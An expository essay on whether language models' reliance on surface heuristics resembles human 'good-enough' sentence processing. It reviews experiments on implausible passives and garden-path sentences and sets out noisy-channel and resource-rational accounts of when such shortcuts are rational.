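# Language Model Heuristics: Failures or Rational Good-Enough Processing

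## Background on good-enough processing and shortcut learning

When people hear the sentence "The dog was bitten by the man" and are asked who did the biting, some answer that the dog did. The words are familiar and the grammar is ordinary, but dogs bite people far more often than people bite dogs, and these listeners report the event they would expect instead of the one the sentence describes. Psycholinguists explain such errors by good-enough processing, the hypothesis that people build only as detailed a reading of a sentence as the task seems to need.

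Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also sometimes base their answers on surface cues and on what is plausible. Machine learning researchers usually call this shortcut learning and treat it as a failure. Two fields therefore describe rather similar behaviour but judge it differently, and anyone assessing such an error in a model needs the basic ideas of both.

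### Two routes to a meaning

Parsing means finding the structure in a string of words and using it to interpret them. Part of that interpretation is a set of thematic roles, which specify who does what to whom. The agent performs the action, and the patient is affected by it. In an active sentence such as "The dog bit the man", the agent comes first. In a passive sentence such as "The dog was bitten by the man", the patient comes first, and this order is marked by a form of "be", a participle and often the word "by". Listeners who use those markers reach the literal reading, in which the man bites the dog, while listeners who rely on general knowledge of dogs and men reach the plausible reading, in which the dog bites the man. A sentence is implausible when the two readings conflict, as they do here.

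Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, use this same sentence to separate two routes to a meaning. One applies the grammar and ignores what the listener knows about dogs. The other relies on heuristics, rules that reach an answer from part of the available information. The psycholinguist Fernanda Ferreira had proposed two of them in 2003. Under the word-order heuristic, the first noun in a noun-verb-noun string is the agent. Under the plausibility heuristic, the listener adopts whichever reading best fits world knowledge. The agent that each rule picks out depends on the sentence:

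| Sentence | Agent by grammar | Agent by word order | Agent by plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | dog | dog | dog |
| The man bit the dog | man | man | dog |
| The man was bitten by the dog | dog | man | dog |
| The dog was bitten by the man | man | dog | dog |

Both heuristics go wrong together only in the last row, which is why the implausible passive is such a useful test sentence. "The dog bit the man" is useless as a test because careful parsing and both heuristics lead to the same answer, so a correct reply could come from careful parsing or from no parsing at all.

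Ferreira needed both heuristics to explain her experimental data, and gave word order more weight. Because her listeners still got the roles right most of the time, she assumed that a grammatical route runs alongside the heuristics and usually determines the interpretation. Christianson and colleagues caution that although the grammatical route always produces the literal meaning, that meaning may not be the appropriate one, for instance when the listener has reason to think the speaker misspoke.

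### The origin of "good enough"

The term "good-enough" goes back to Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002), in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*. They challenged the traditional view that the mind computes a complete and accurate representation of each sentence. They argued that processing is sometimes only partial, and that a wrong interpretation can persist even after the listener has reanalysed the sentence.

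In *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension*, Ferreira and Patson (2007) argue that a rough understanding is often enough because listeners usually want to reply, follow an instruction or nod at the right moment, and rarely have to prove that they understood. In "The singer saw the audience member with the binoculars", either person could have the binoculars. If it doesn't matter to the conversation, the listener may never decide who has them. Shallow processing also leads people to miss false assumptions. When asked how many of each type of animal Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's.

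People may rely on good-enough processing partly because speakers make mistakes. Someone who says "I left the briefcase in my cigar" has swapped two nouns, and a listener who insisted on the literal reading would miss the point. Listeners also have little time, and one who spent a second or two reanalysing each difficult sentence would fall further and further behind in a conversation. Ferreira and Patson compare this with research by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, who found that a decision-maker short of time and resources does better with a few "fast and frugal" heuristics than with a procedure that consults every relevant fact. Following that model, Ferreira and Patson describe the use of heuristics as "in fact adaptive". However, the evidence they cite comes from decision-making, not sentence comprehension. For language, they were proposing a programme of research, which would include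 finding out whether time pressure makes people's reading shallower.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

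If the model picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77 in the textbook's example, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Such products become tiny over a long text, so researchers add logarithms instead. The log-probability of "all the" is ln 0.44 + ln 0.77, which is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the text.

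Although none of this is specific to answering questions, a question works as a prompt because answers are likely continuations of questions. For example, after "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability. Developers strengthen this tendency after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. They train the model first on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses where a rater preferred one, and finally on problems, such as those in mathematics, whose answers a program can check.

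An experimenter can therefore study how a model handles a sentence by measuring its word probabilities directly or by asking it a question, and the results may disagree. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate the two methods with the fragment "The keys to the cabinet". The direct method compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The prompting method puts the fragment inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of the same two words as the answer. A model that performed the prompted task perfectly would give the same probabilities under both methods.

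Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, all now several generations old. Direct measurement generally gave results as good as prompting or better, and the two methods agreed less the further the question moved from plain next-word prediction. A wrong answer to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant grammar. For example, a model might favour "man" after "The dog was bitten by the man. The one who did the biting was the", but answer "the dog" when the question is asked in another form. Direct measurement requires token probabilities, which companies often withhold. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for its chat models.

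Many newer models also produce reasoning tokens, text they generate to work through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, models use these tokens to break down a prompt and consider several approaches. OpenAI's API does not show the tokens, but customers pay for them. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* reports that at medium effort and above, adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message did not stop Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, from thinking, so experimenters cannot always get a model's quick first answer just by asking for it.

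### How training rewards the wrong cue

A language model learns to process sentences through training, which scores its answers without regard to how it reached them. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy case to show the consequence. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like. A rule about shape and a rule about position gave the same label for every training picture, so they earned the same score.

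A model can learn a shortcut even when the correlation is imperfect. If the dog were the biter in 98 of 100 training sentences about dogs, people and bites, a model that always answered "the dog" would be right 98 times, and only the two errors would push it towards using the grammar. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the most common training objective for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Larger datasets do not reliably help, since they tend to contain the same regularities.

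In one real case of shortcut learning, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. In language, researchers found that BERT, a widely used model from 2018, could beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not". Like the rule "the first noun is the agent", this heuristic uses one part of the input and ignores the rest.

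Before 2020, researchers already knew of shortcut learning under other names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues brought these together under one term. They did not think shortcut learning was unique to machines, and gave the example of rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences of colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Even so, they considered it clear that shortcut learning "is to be avoided".

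### One behaviour, two verdicts

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, so calling a heuristic a shortcut already implies that it fails. Calling processing "good enough" likewise implies that it succeeds, because success is defined as meeting the listener's needs at that moment. It is safer to use "shortcut" neutrally for any heuristic in a trained model, and to treat whether it fails as an empirical question.

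Asami and Sugawara (2024) connect the two literatures in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, a study of BERT variants. They call it "too hasty" to regard models' reliance on heuristics as a flaw, arguing that people also rely on heuristics to save mental effort. People can still read in detail when a task such as proofreading demands it. Asami and Sugawara therefore see a model's heuristics as showing potential for human-like performance, and suggest that building in such heuristics could make systems more efficient.

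The argument counters the tendency to treat an error as proof of a defect merely because a machine made it, but it does not show that the heuristics are good. A model's resemblance to people does not establish whether people had a good reason for using the heuristic, whether the model shares that reason, or what happens when the heuristic fails.

It helps to ask separately whether a model's behaviour is human-like, rational and safe. It is human-like if the model and people make errors on the same sentences and under the same conditions. It is rational if the shortcut does at least as well in expectation as fuller processing, taking into account both the effort of thinking and the harm from errors. Its safety depends on what happens when the shortcut fails, including in rare cases and cases that someone causes deliberately. Some invented cases show how the answers to these questions can differ.

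A listener who takes "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man has some excuse in conversation, because the next sentence is already coming. That excuse does not apply to a model that makes the same mistake while entering a written complaint into an official record. The model has time to spare, and its mistake creates a false entry, so the shortcut is not rational there, even though the error is human-like.

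A factory program might identify parts by their position on a tray, as the network did with the stars and moons, while a person would look at their shape. As long as each part always lies in its own place, the program's rule takes little computation and is never wrong, so it would be odd to make the program slower just to resemble a person. Geirhos and colleagues themselves note that developers may want better than human performance in medical or safety-critical uses.

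An assistant might approve invoices if their wording and layout look familiar. Over a year of ordinary invoices, the assistant may make so few mistakes that checking every invoice in full would cost more than the mistakes do, which makes the shortcut rational for those invoices. But a fraudster who works out the rule can write as many invoices as he likes to fit it.

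## How often people misread sentences

To call a model's error human-like, we need an estimate of how often people make the same error. The best-known figures come from three listening experiments that Fernanda Ferreira published in 2003 as *The Misinterpretation of Noncanonical Sentences*. The error rate depends heavily on the kind of sentence and on the question that follows it. Psychologists still disagree about whether people make these errors while reading or only when answering questions about the sentence.

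### Naming the agent

Ferreira's college students heard a clearly spoken sentence and then named either the "do-er" or the "acted-on" in it, with little pressure to hurry. The sentences were active, passive or cleft. A cleft emphasises one noun by giving it a clause of its own. The do-er comes first in a subject cleft, such as "It was the dog that bit the man", as it does in an active sentence, while the acted-on comes first in an object cleft, such as "It was the man that the dog bit". Ferreira made plausible and implausible versions of each type.

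Cutter, Paterson and Filik, in *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*, give the approximate accuracy across the three experiments. Listeners were right about 96% of the time when the agent came first, whether or not the sentence was plausible. When the patient came first, accuracy fell to about 86% on plausible sentences and 72% on implausible ones.

The same work also gives figures of 93.5% for actives and 81.5% for passives, which can look inconsistent with the ones above. *Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember* (Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues, 2019) quotes them and explains that they cover only plausible sentences in which either noun could be the agent. The 12-point gap therefore appears even when world knowledge favours neither reading. Rarity does not explain the gap either, because subject clefts are much less common than passives,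 yet Ferreira's listeners understood them as well as ordinary actives.

It is safer to treat the 28% error rate on implausible patient-first sentences as an upper limit on how often listeners reversed the roles. Each sentence has two nouns, so the only likely wrong answer is the other noun, and a listener who lost track and guessed could make the same error as one who reversed the roles. The guesser would also be right about half the time.

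In 2010 Christianson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different kind of question. They analysed answers from 72 people, who heard a sentence such as "The angler was caught by the fish" and then saw "Catcher = fish?" or "Catchee = fish?" on a screen and pressed a button for yes or no. Half the questions named the other noun. Accuracy was as follows:

| Sentence heard | Question about the agent ("Catcher") | Question about the patient ("Catchee") |
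|---|---|---|
| The angler caught the fish | 99.5% | 78% |
| The fish caught the angler | 91% | 77% |
| The fish was caught by the angler | 90% | 83% |
| The angler was caught by the fish | 74% | 75% |

The results in the agent column are much like Ferreira's. In the patient column, neither plausibility nor the passive made a reliable difference, and people got 22% of the questions wrong even after "The angler caught the fish". Almost no one can have misunderstood that sentence, since people answered 99.5% of the agent questions about it correctly. "Catchee" is an odd word, and working out what it refers to is probably an extra task. Ferreira, whose participants answered in their own words, found no overall difference between agent and patient questions.

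Christianson and colleagues used 24 of Ferreira's items because these had produced the most errors in 2003. This choice made sense because the experiment needed enough wrong answers to analyse, but it means that 74% is the accuracy on unusually difficult sentences.

The same experiment used structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure that one has just heard, to test how participants had parsed the sentences. After answering each question, participants described a drawing of a simple action. If they had parsed the earlier sentence as a passive, they should have been slightly more likely to describe the drawing with a passive. They were, after plausible sentences. After implausible ones the pattern reversed, and people produced more passives after "The fish caught the angler" than after "The angler was caught by the fish". Christianson and colleagues concluded that listeners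 had tried to reconcile the grammar with the more sensible event, and had sometimes changed the structure, or at least the roles, to do so.

The effect was small, since passives made up at most about one in twenty descriptions in any condition. It was unrelated to people's answers and remained when the researchers kept only correctly answered trials. The priming results suggest that plausibility affects more than the final answer, but they don't show that people who answer wrongly have parsed the sentence wrongly.

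### First readings that persist

Garden-path sentences lead readers to an interpretation that a later word rules out. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", readers first think Anna dressed the baby. But "the baby" must be the subject of "spit up", so the correct reading is that Anna dressed herself.

In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001), participants seemed to work out that the baby spat up while still believing that Anna had dressed the baby, although no single analysis of the sentence allows both. This challenged researchers' general assumption that readers either repair such a sentence completely or fail to make sense of it. The wrong belief was less common after "While Anna dressed the baby splashed in the tub", because people do not usually dress a baby that is splashing in a tub.

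Ferreira and Patson report that after reading "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", most people wrongly answer "yes" to "Did Mary bathe the baby?" This error rate is far higher than the rate for implausible passives. However, both results rely on answers to questions, and the questions themselves could have caused the mistakes. "Did Mary bathe the baby?" suggests the wrong reading to the reader.

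### Errors in reading or in answering

Markus Bader and Michael Meng made the most direct case that the errors come from the question people are asked about the sentence. In 2018 they gave German speakers sentences modelled on Ferreira's and asked them to name the actor or the one acted on, and to judge quickly whether the sentence was plausible. A person who hears that a roast ruined a chef can call it implausible only by assigning the roles correctly, since a chef ruining a roast is ordinary. Participants judged plausibility accurately for every type of sentence but made errors in naming the roles, sometimes for a sentence they had just judged correctly.

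Bader and Meng argue that people parse these sentences correctly but go wrong when they use a heuristic to retrieve the answer from memory. When asked for the "do-er", people look for a noun with the usual features of an agent, such as an early position in the sentence or a meaning that suits the action. In "The dog was bitten by the man", both features point to the dog. The subtitle of Levi Riven's thesis, *The Metalinguistic Buffer Effect* (2017), similarly contrasts good comprehension with "good enough" linguistic judgement.

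Less direct questions also produce a much smaller effect. Cutter and colleagues point to three 2013 experiments by Edward Gibson and colleagues, who explain misreadings as reasonable guesses about what a speaker meant. Participants read implausible sentences such as "The girl was kicked by the ball" and answered questions such as "Did the girl kick something/someone?" They misread passives more often than actives, but only by 1.8, 4.1 and 2.8 percentage points.

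Paolazzi and colleagues measured both reading times and answers in four experiments in which participants pressed a key to reveal each word. If readers start by treating the first noun as the agent and then correct themselves, passives should take longer to read. The researchers compared reading times on the trials that people answered correctly, where any such correction must have taken place. In all four experiments, participants read passives faster than actives, either at the verb or in the first words of the "by" phrase.

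Their explanation is that the extra words in a passive make the next word easier to predict. In one large collection of English text, the probability that a verb comes next is 0.66 after an opening noun phrase and 0.92 after a noun phrase followed by "was". Surprisal, the negative log-probability that psycholinguists use to measure this kind of difficulty, therefore falls from 0.42 to 0.08. People also read the verb faster in active sentences with "was", such as "The guitarist was rejecting the singer", than in simple actives, as this explanation would predict.

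The accuracy results were different. In the first experiment, people answered questions about passives and actives equally well, but only some of those questions concerned who did what. In the other three, people made more errors on passives. In the fourth and largest experiment, with 96 participants, accuracy was 79.8% for passives and 85.4% for actives. People who did worse on a test of verbal working memory tended to show a larger gap, but the correlation was weak (−0.2) and did not hold up in a fuller statistical model. Paolazzi and colleagues conclude that passives are easy to interpret but hard to hold in memory while answering a question.

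Two things limit that conclusion. The sentences were about equally plausible with the roles reversed, so the experiments tested the word-order heuristic but not the plausibility heuristic. Kiel Christianson, who reviewed the paper, also pointed out that readers might apply the heuristic only after the sentence ends, in which case its effects would not appear while they were still reading. Paolazzi and colleagues replied that this would be more like a strategy for the task than a way of understanding language.

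Cutter and colleagues addressed the first gap by using implausible sentences and asking no questions about them. Sixty younger and sixty older adults read a sentence such as "It was the king that was executed by the peasant". In the next sentence, either the peasant rode back to the countryside or the king rode back to his castle. Readers who had understood the first sentence correctly should have stumbled when the king rode back, because he had been executed, while those who had reversed the roles should have stumbled when the peasant did. For comparison, other participants read the version with the agent first, "It was the peasant that executed the king".

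Readers did slow down when they read that the dead king rode home. After the agent-first version, they spent an average of 1,141 milliseconds on the last phrase when the king rode home and 1,031 when the peasant did, a difference of 110 milliseconds. After the patient-first version, the difference was 128 milliseconds. In the statistical analysis, the evidence was about 22 to 1 against any effect of word order on the size of this slowdown. Older readers were slower throughout, but they showed no more sign of reversing the roles than younger readers did.

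A rough calculation shows how large the slowdown would have been if readers had reversed the roles as often as Ferreira's listeners gave wrong answers, which was for 28% of patient-first sentences and 4% of agent-first ones. Readers who reversed the roles would find the peasant's journey odd instead, so each reversed reading would cancel out a correct one. The average slowdown would then be 1 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.44 of its full size after patient-first sentences, and 1 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.92 after agent-first ones. Cutter and colleagues measured a slowdown of 110 milliseconds for agent-first sentences, so the slowdown for patient-first sentences should have been about 53 milliseconds, but it was more than twice that.

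This is strong evidence that people who read at their own pace usually get the roles right. It is weaker evidence about listeners, such as Ferreira's participants, who can't set the pace or go back to earlier words.

### What the good-enough side can answer

The defence is fairly convincing for garden-path sentences. Ferreira and Patson describe an experiment in which participants reported the sentence they had read, immediately or after a delay, instead of answering a yes-or-no question. Most still included the claim that Mary had bathed the baby. In 2013, Timothy Slattery and colleagues found traces of the wrong reading without asking participants to report anything. They followed garden-path sentences with a second sentence that fitted only the correct interpretation, and readers slowed down there if the wrong interpretation had been plausible. Cutter and colleagues used essentially the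 same test on passives and found no trace of misreading.

Even so, some of the errors may have little to do with the first reading and may instead come from general confusion. In a 2022 study of Czech, Jan Chromý found that garden-path sentences also led to more wrong answers about interpretations that the grammar had never suggested.

For passives, the best reply comes from event-related potentials, which are voltage changes at the scalp after an event such as the appearance of a word. The N400 is a negative shift about 400 milliseconds after a word, usually larger when the word fits poorly with the meaning so far. The P600 is a positive shift at around 600 milliseconds that researchers often link to reworking the grammar. In 2005 Albert Kim and Lee Osterhout recorded responses to sentences such as "The hearty meal was devouring the kids". The grammar is fine but the meaning is absurd, so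 one would expect an N400. They found a P600 instead, as if readers had seen at once that kids devour meals and had then tried to make the grammar agree.

In *(Mis)interpretations of implausible passive sentences pattern with N400 amplitudes*, Rabovsky, Matsuki and McRae showed participants passives such as "The doctor was treated by the patient" and compared their brain responses with their interpretations. The second noun in an implausible sentence produced a larger N400 than in a plausible one when participants went on to interpret the sentence correctly, but not when they misinterpreted it.

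This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone parses the sentence correctly and some people later retrieve the wrong noun. The difference was already present when the noun appeared, and people who later answered wrongly seem not to have registered anything strange. But they may not have built a complete reversed reading. A reader whose attention had drifted might also show a small N400 and then answer with whatever seemed likely. The result of Rabovsky and colleagues therefore indicates that some of the errors arise during reading, but not what form the misreading takes.

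Brain responses don't always support the good-enough account either. In 2018 Zhiying Qian and colleagues measured the P600, a brain response, at the point where a garden-path sentence reveals its true structure. It was larger than in sentences with a clarifying comma, as expected if readers were reanalysing. But it was no larger on trials that people answered correctly than on trials they got wrong, so wrong answers did not seem to come from a failure to try to reanalyse the sentence.

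Chantavarin (2021), in *Examining The Competing Interpretations Hypothesis in the Comprehension of Noncanonical Structures*, used Ferreira's design in one reading and one listening experiment to find out which passives people misinterpret. People made more errors as the reversed event became more plausible, but only if it was more plausible than the literal one. The effect disappeared when the two were equally plausible, as in "The customer was thanked by the clerk". Chantavarin argues that people settle on one reading and revise the roles if that reading seems wrong. The pattern could also fit Bader and Meng's account, in which plausibility is one of the cues for retrieval.

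On balance, wrong first readings of garden-path sentences do persist in the reader's understanding. When readers of implausible passives are asked directly who did what to whom, most of their errors probably arise in answering the question, with a smaller share coming from shallow reading.

### How much of the theory survives

Good-enough processing combines several claims, some better supported than others. The claim that people leave ambiguities unresolved has reasonable support. In 2008 Benjamin Swets and colleagues used sentences that opened with phrases like "The maid of the princess who scratched herself", in which either woman could have done the scratching. Participants read these faster than unambiguous versions, which suggests that they had not bothered to choose. But when Pavel Logačev and Shravan Vasishth modelled the same data in 2016, they concluded that readers rarely leave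 the choice open.

The experiment by Swets and colleagues also supports the claim that the task determines how deeply people read. The advantage for ambiguous sentences appeared only when participants expected superficial questions, not when they expected questions about the scratching. Veena Dwivedi found something similar in 2013 with "Every boy climbed a tree", which most people take to involve several trees. A following sentence about a single tree slowed people down when they had to say how many trees there were, but not when they had no questions to answer. Nobody has established which tasks call for deeper reading. Bader and Meng's participants did well at judging plausibility and worse at naming the agent, although both tasks require working out the roles.

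The evidence is most mixed for the claim that people use heuristics to parse. The word-order heuristic predicts people's answers well, including their success with subject clefts, but researchers have found little evidence of it in reading times. Plausibility clearly affects answers too, and perhaps some early brain responses. Researchers have not agreed on a list of heuristics, so it is easy to propose a new one to explain any given error.

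People usually interpret sentences correctly. When listeners have to name a role, they make errors on about 4% of sentences with the agent first, 14% of plausible sentences with the patient first, and 28% of implausible ones. With less direct questions, the extra errors on implausible passives fall to a few percentage points. Most people end up with the wrong belief only for garden-path sentences, which experimenters design to mislead.

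### A fair human baseline

A model that gets 26% of implausible passives wrong matches the human error rate from 2010, but the match means little unless the model and the people did the same task. Both need to be tested on the same sentences, including the matching actives. On questions about the agent, Christianson and colleagues' participants made 17 percentage points more errors on implausible passives than on implausible actives. If a model does equally badly on both, it has some other problem, even if its error rate on the passives matches the human one. Researchers should not choose items because people failed them, unless they also test the model on items chosen because it failed them.

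People and models also have to be asked the same question. In that experiment, with the same people and sentences, the 17-point difference shrank to 2 points when the question was about the patient. Comparing a model's answers to "Who did the biting?" with people's judgments of whether the sentence was plausible would reveal almost nothing about how either of them reads.

Time pressure should also match as closely as possible. People who must respond at once are a reasonable comparison for a model that answers immediately, while people who can reread and reconsider are a better comparison for a model that first produces reasoning tokens. Looking at individual scores also helps. In the third experiment by Paolazzi and colleagues, 15 of the 60 participants performed no better than chance on active sentences, so the average included people who may not have been following the task.

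Ferreira's listeners had to answer from memory, whereas a language model still has the sentence in its prompt when it answers. The model should therefore be compared with people who can see the sentence while they answer. If Bader and Meng are right, those people should make far fewer errors than Ferreira's listeners, and a model that matched the listeners' 28% error rate would be doing much worse than them.

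## What would make a misreading rational

Even if a model makes the same errors as people, the errors may not be rational in either. There are two main ways to defend a misreading as rational. According to noisy-channel accounts, people sometimes reject the literal reading because the speaker probably meant something else. According to resource-rational accounts, they sometimes settle for a quick reading because a careful one would take more effort than it is worth. Each defence can hold without the other. A listener with unlimited time would still correct a speaker's slip, and a busy reader might skim a sentence even if every word was certain to be right.

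### Guessing what the speaker meant

Speakers misspeak, writers mistype and listeners mishear. Gibson, in *Language processing over a noisy channel*, gives the example of "thirty sows and pigs" in a river turning into "thirty thousand pigs". Engineers call a link that can garble a message, such as a bad telephone line, a noisy channel. Noisy-channel inference means working out the intended message by weighing how likely it is against how likely errors are to have turned it into the words received. Bayes' rule gives the formula:

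P(intended | received) ∝ P(intended) × P(received | intended)

The left side is the probability that the speaker intended a particular sentence, given the words the listener received. On the right, P(intended) is the prior, the probability that someone would intend that sentence in the first place. The prior is higher for sentences that describe ordinary events or have common structures. P(received | intended) is the noise model, the probability that the listener would receive these words if the speaker intended that sentence. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener multiplies the two numbers for each candidate sentence, then divides each product by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

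In "The mother gave the candle the daughter", the candle literally receives the daughter. The speaker may have meant that, or may have meant "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" and dropped the "to". Suppose that these are the only two candidates, and that speakers mean the plausible event 999 times in 1,000. Suppose also that a sentence arrives without errors with a probability of 0.98 and loses its "to" with a probability of 0.01. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

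- Plausible reading: 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999
- Literal reading: 0.001 × 0.98 = 0.00098

The plausible reading has a probability of 0.00999 ÷ 0.01097, or about 91%. A dropped word is unlikely, but a mother giving her daughter to a candle is much less likely.

"The mother gave the daughter to the candle" describes the same absurd event, but here the speaker would have had to add a "to" by mistake. If the probability of that is 0.001, the two products are 0.000999 and 0.00098, and the plausible reading gets only about 50%. The same invented numbers can be applied to sentences that need two errors, if the errors are independent:

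| Sentence received | Error needed | Probability of the error | Probability of the plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | One word dropped | 0.01 | 91% |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle | One word added | 0.001 | 50% |
| The ball kicked the girl | Two words dropped | 0.0001 | 9% |
| The girl was kicked by the ball | Two words added | 0.000001 | 0.1% |

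A speaker is more likely to drop a particular word than to add a particular word, because there are only a few words in the sentence to drop but thousands that could be added. This is an example of what statisticians call the size principle.

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested four predictions of this account. According to MIT News, they recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. After reading "The mother gave the candle the daughter", for instance, participants answered the yes-or-no question "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" Answering "yes" indicated the plausible reading, in which the daughter receives the candle. In the basic version, each participant saw 10 implausible sentences among 70 plausible ones.

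In another version, the researchers put errors into half of the 60 filler sentences by adding a word, leaving one out or swapping neighbouring words. In a third they raised the share of implausible sentences from 1 in 8 to 5 in 16. The results, which Gibson gives as the percentage of literal readings, matched all four predictions:

| People should read literally more often when | Literal readings | Literal readings otherwise |
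|---|---|---|
| A plausible sentence is two edits away, not one | 93.4% | 56.1% |
| The error would be an added word, not a dropped one | 66.1% | 46.0% |
| The other sentences contain no errors | 56.1% | 42.7% |
| Implausible sentences are more common | 72.6% | 56.1% |

The last three rows cover only sentences one edit from a plausible one. The formula shows why the other sentences matter. If the prior for the literal reading of the first candle sentence rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the probability of the plausible reading falls from 91% to 50%. If the prior stays at 0.001 but dropped words become twice as common and the probability of error-free transmission falls to 0.97, the probability of the plausible reading rises to 95%.

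The experiments show that people's readings change in the direction the formula predicts. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, made a stronger claim than they support when he told MIT News that this mental proofreading is "a well-calibrated process". Calibration would require the size of the change to match how often speakers really make each error. A listener who always chose the more probable reading would give the same answer whether its probability was 55% or 91%, so the mixture of answers suggests either that people estimate the probabilities differently or that they choose each reading only some of the time.

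Later experiments found that people consider who is speaking. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reports that listeners in a 2017 experiment chose the plausible reading more often when the speaker had a strong foreign accent. This happened with sentences that needed one edit but not with actives and passives, which need two. In a 2018 experiment, Rachel Ryskin and colleagues asked people to retype what they were told were transcripts of speech, correcting any mistakes. One group saw many sentences with swapped words, such as "in the time of nick", while another saw a mixture of errors. The first group was more likely to change "The oven cleaned the grandmother" to "The grandmother cleaned the oven". They had apparently learned what kind of mistakes the speaker made, as well as how often.

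### When it is right to stop thinking

Noisy-channel inference assumes that the listener has compared the candidates. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, consider whether that comparison is worth making. They define the best heuristic for a situation as the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the expected value of the resources it uses, including time and attention that the person could have spent on something else, such as the next sentence in a conversation.

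The same reasoning applies to each further step of thought. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, give the standard definition of the value of a computation:

value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation

A person should keep thinking until no available computation has a positive value. A computation that achieves nothing by itself can still have a positive value if it makes a useful later one possible. But rereading a sentence has no value if the answer will be the same whatever the reader finds.

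Suppose that a listener can guess who did what from plausibility alone, and that the guess is wrong once in 1,000 sentences. Each mistake leads to 100 seconds of confusion, which a full parse would prevent. These numbers are again invented. Parsing then saves an average of 0.001 × 100 seconds, or 0.1 seconds, of confusion per sentence. If the parse takes an extra 0.05 seconds, the listener gains 0.05 seconds overall and should do it. If it takes an extra 0.3 seconds, the listener loses 0.2 seconds overall and should accept the guess, although it will sometimes be wrong. If a mistake loses the listener 10,000 seconds, as it might when the sentence is an instruction to a surgeon, parsing saves an average of 10 seconds per sentence, so even the slow parse is worthwhile.

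Doing this calculation for every sentence would take more time than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths think people instead use simple rules that work well enough, because evolution, learning and development have already mostly solved the problem. These processes have limits too, so people's rules will not be perfectly resource-rational.

In at least one well-studied task, people think for too long before answering. Participants judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and they earn more by balancing speed against accuracy. In 2006 Rafal Bogacz and colleagues worked out how much evidence a person should collect before answering in such tasks, and people collected more than that. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are".

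Researchers have also used the value of computation to train language models. Oh and Gobet describe a 2024 method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model's reasoning for how much it helps, minus a penalty for its length. The benefit is how much the reasoning raises the log-probability of the correct answer. Suppose the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9, and the penalty is 0.001 per token. The benefit is ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or about 0.59, so the reward is 0.39 for 200 tokens of reasoning and −0.21 for 800. If the model was already 98% likely to be right and reasoning would raise this to 99%, more than about 10 tokens would make the reward negative. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

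A model may be rational to skip its reasoning because doing so saves computation, but this doesn't justify every shortcut. A model that answers immediately does about the same number of calculations whether it follows the grammar or relies on plausibility, so relying on plausibility saves almost no computation. Plausibility might be a simpler rule that takes up less of the network's capacity and leaves more for other tasks, but someone would have to show that it is.

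### The right rule for a different environment

Whether a rule is rational also depends on where someone uses it. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a good decision strategy must suit both the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment. One of his examples was satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues developed this into the theory of ecological rationality, which holds that people make good use of simple heuristics that exploit regularities in their surroundings.

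Whether guessing from plausibility is a sensible shortcut depends on how often the sentences a listener hears are implausible. When the listener's guess was wrong once in 1,000 sentences, a full parse was worth 0.1 seconds. In an experiment where half the sentences are implausible, the guess is wrong half the time and a full parse is worth 50 seconds. Guessing is then a very poor shortcut, even though the rule and the time lost to each mistake are the same.

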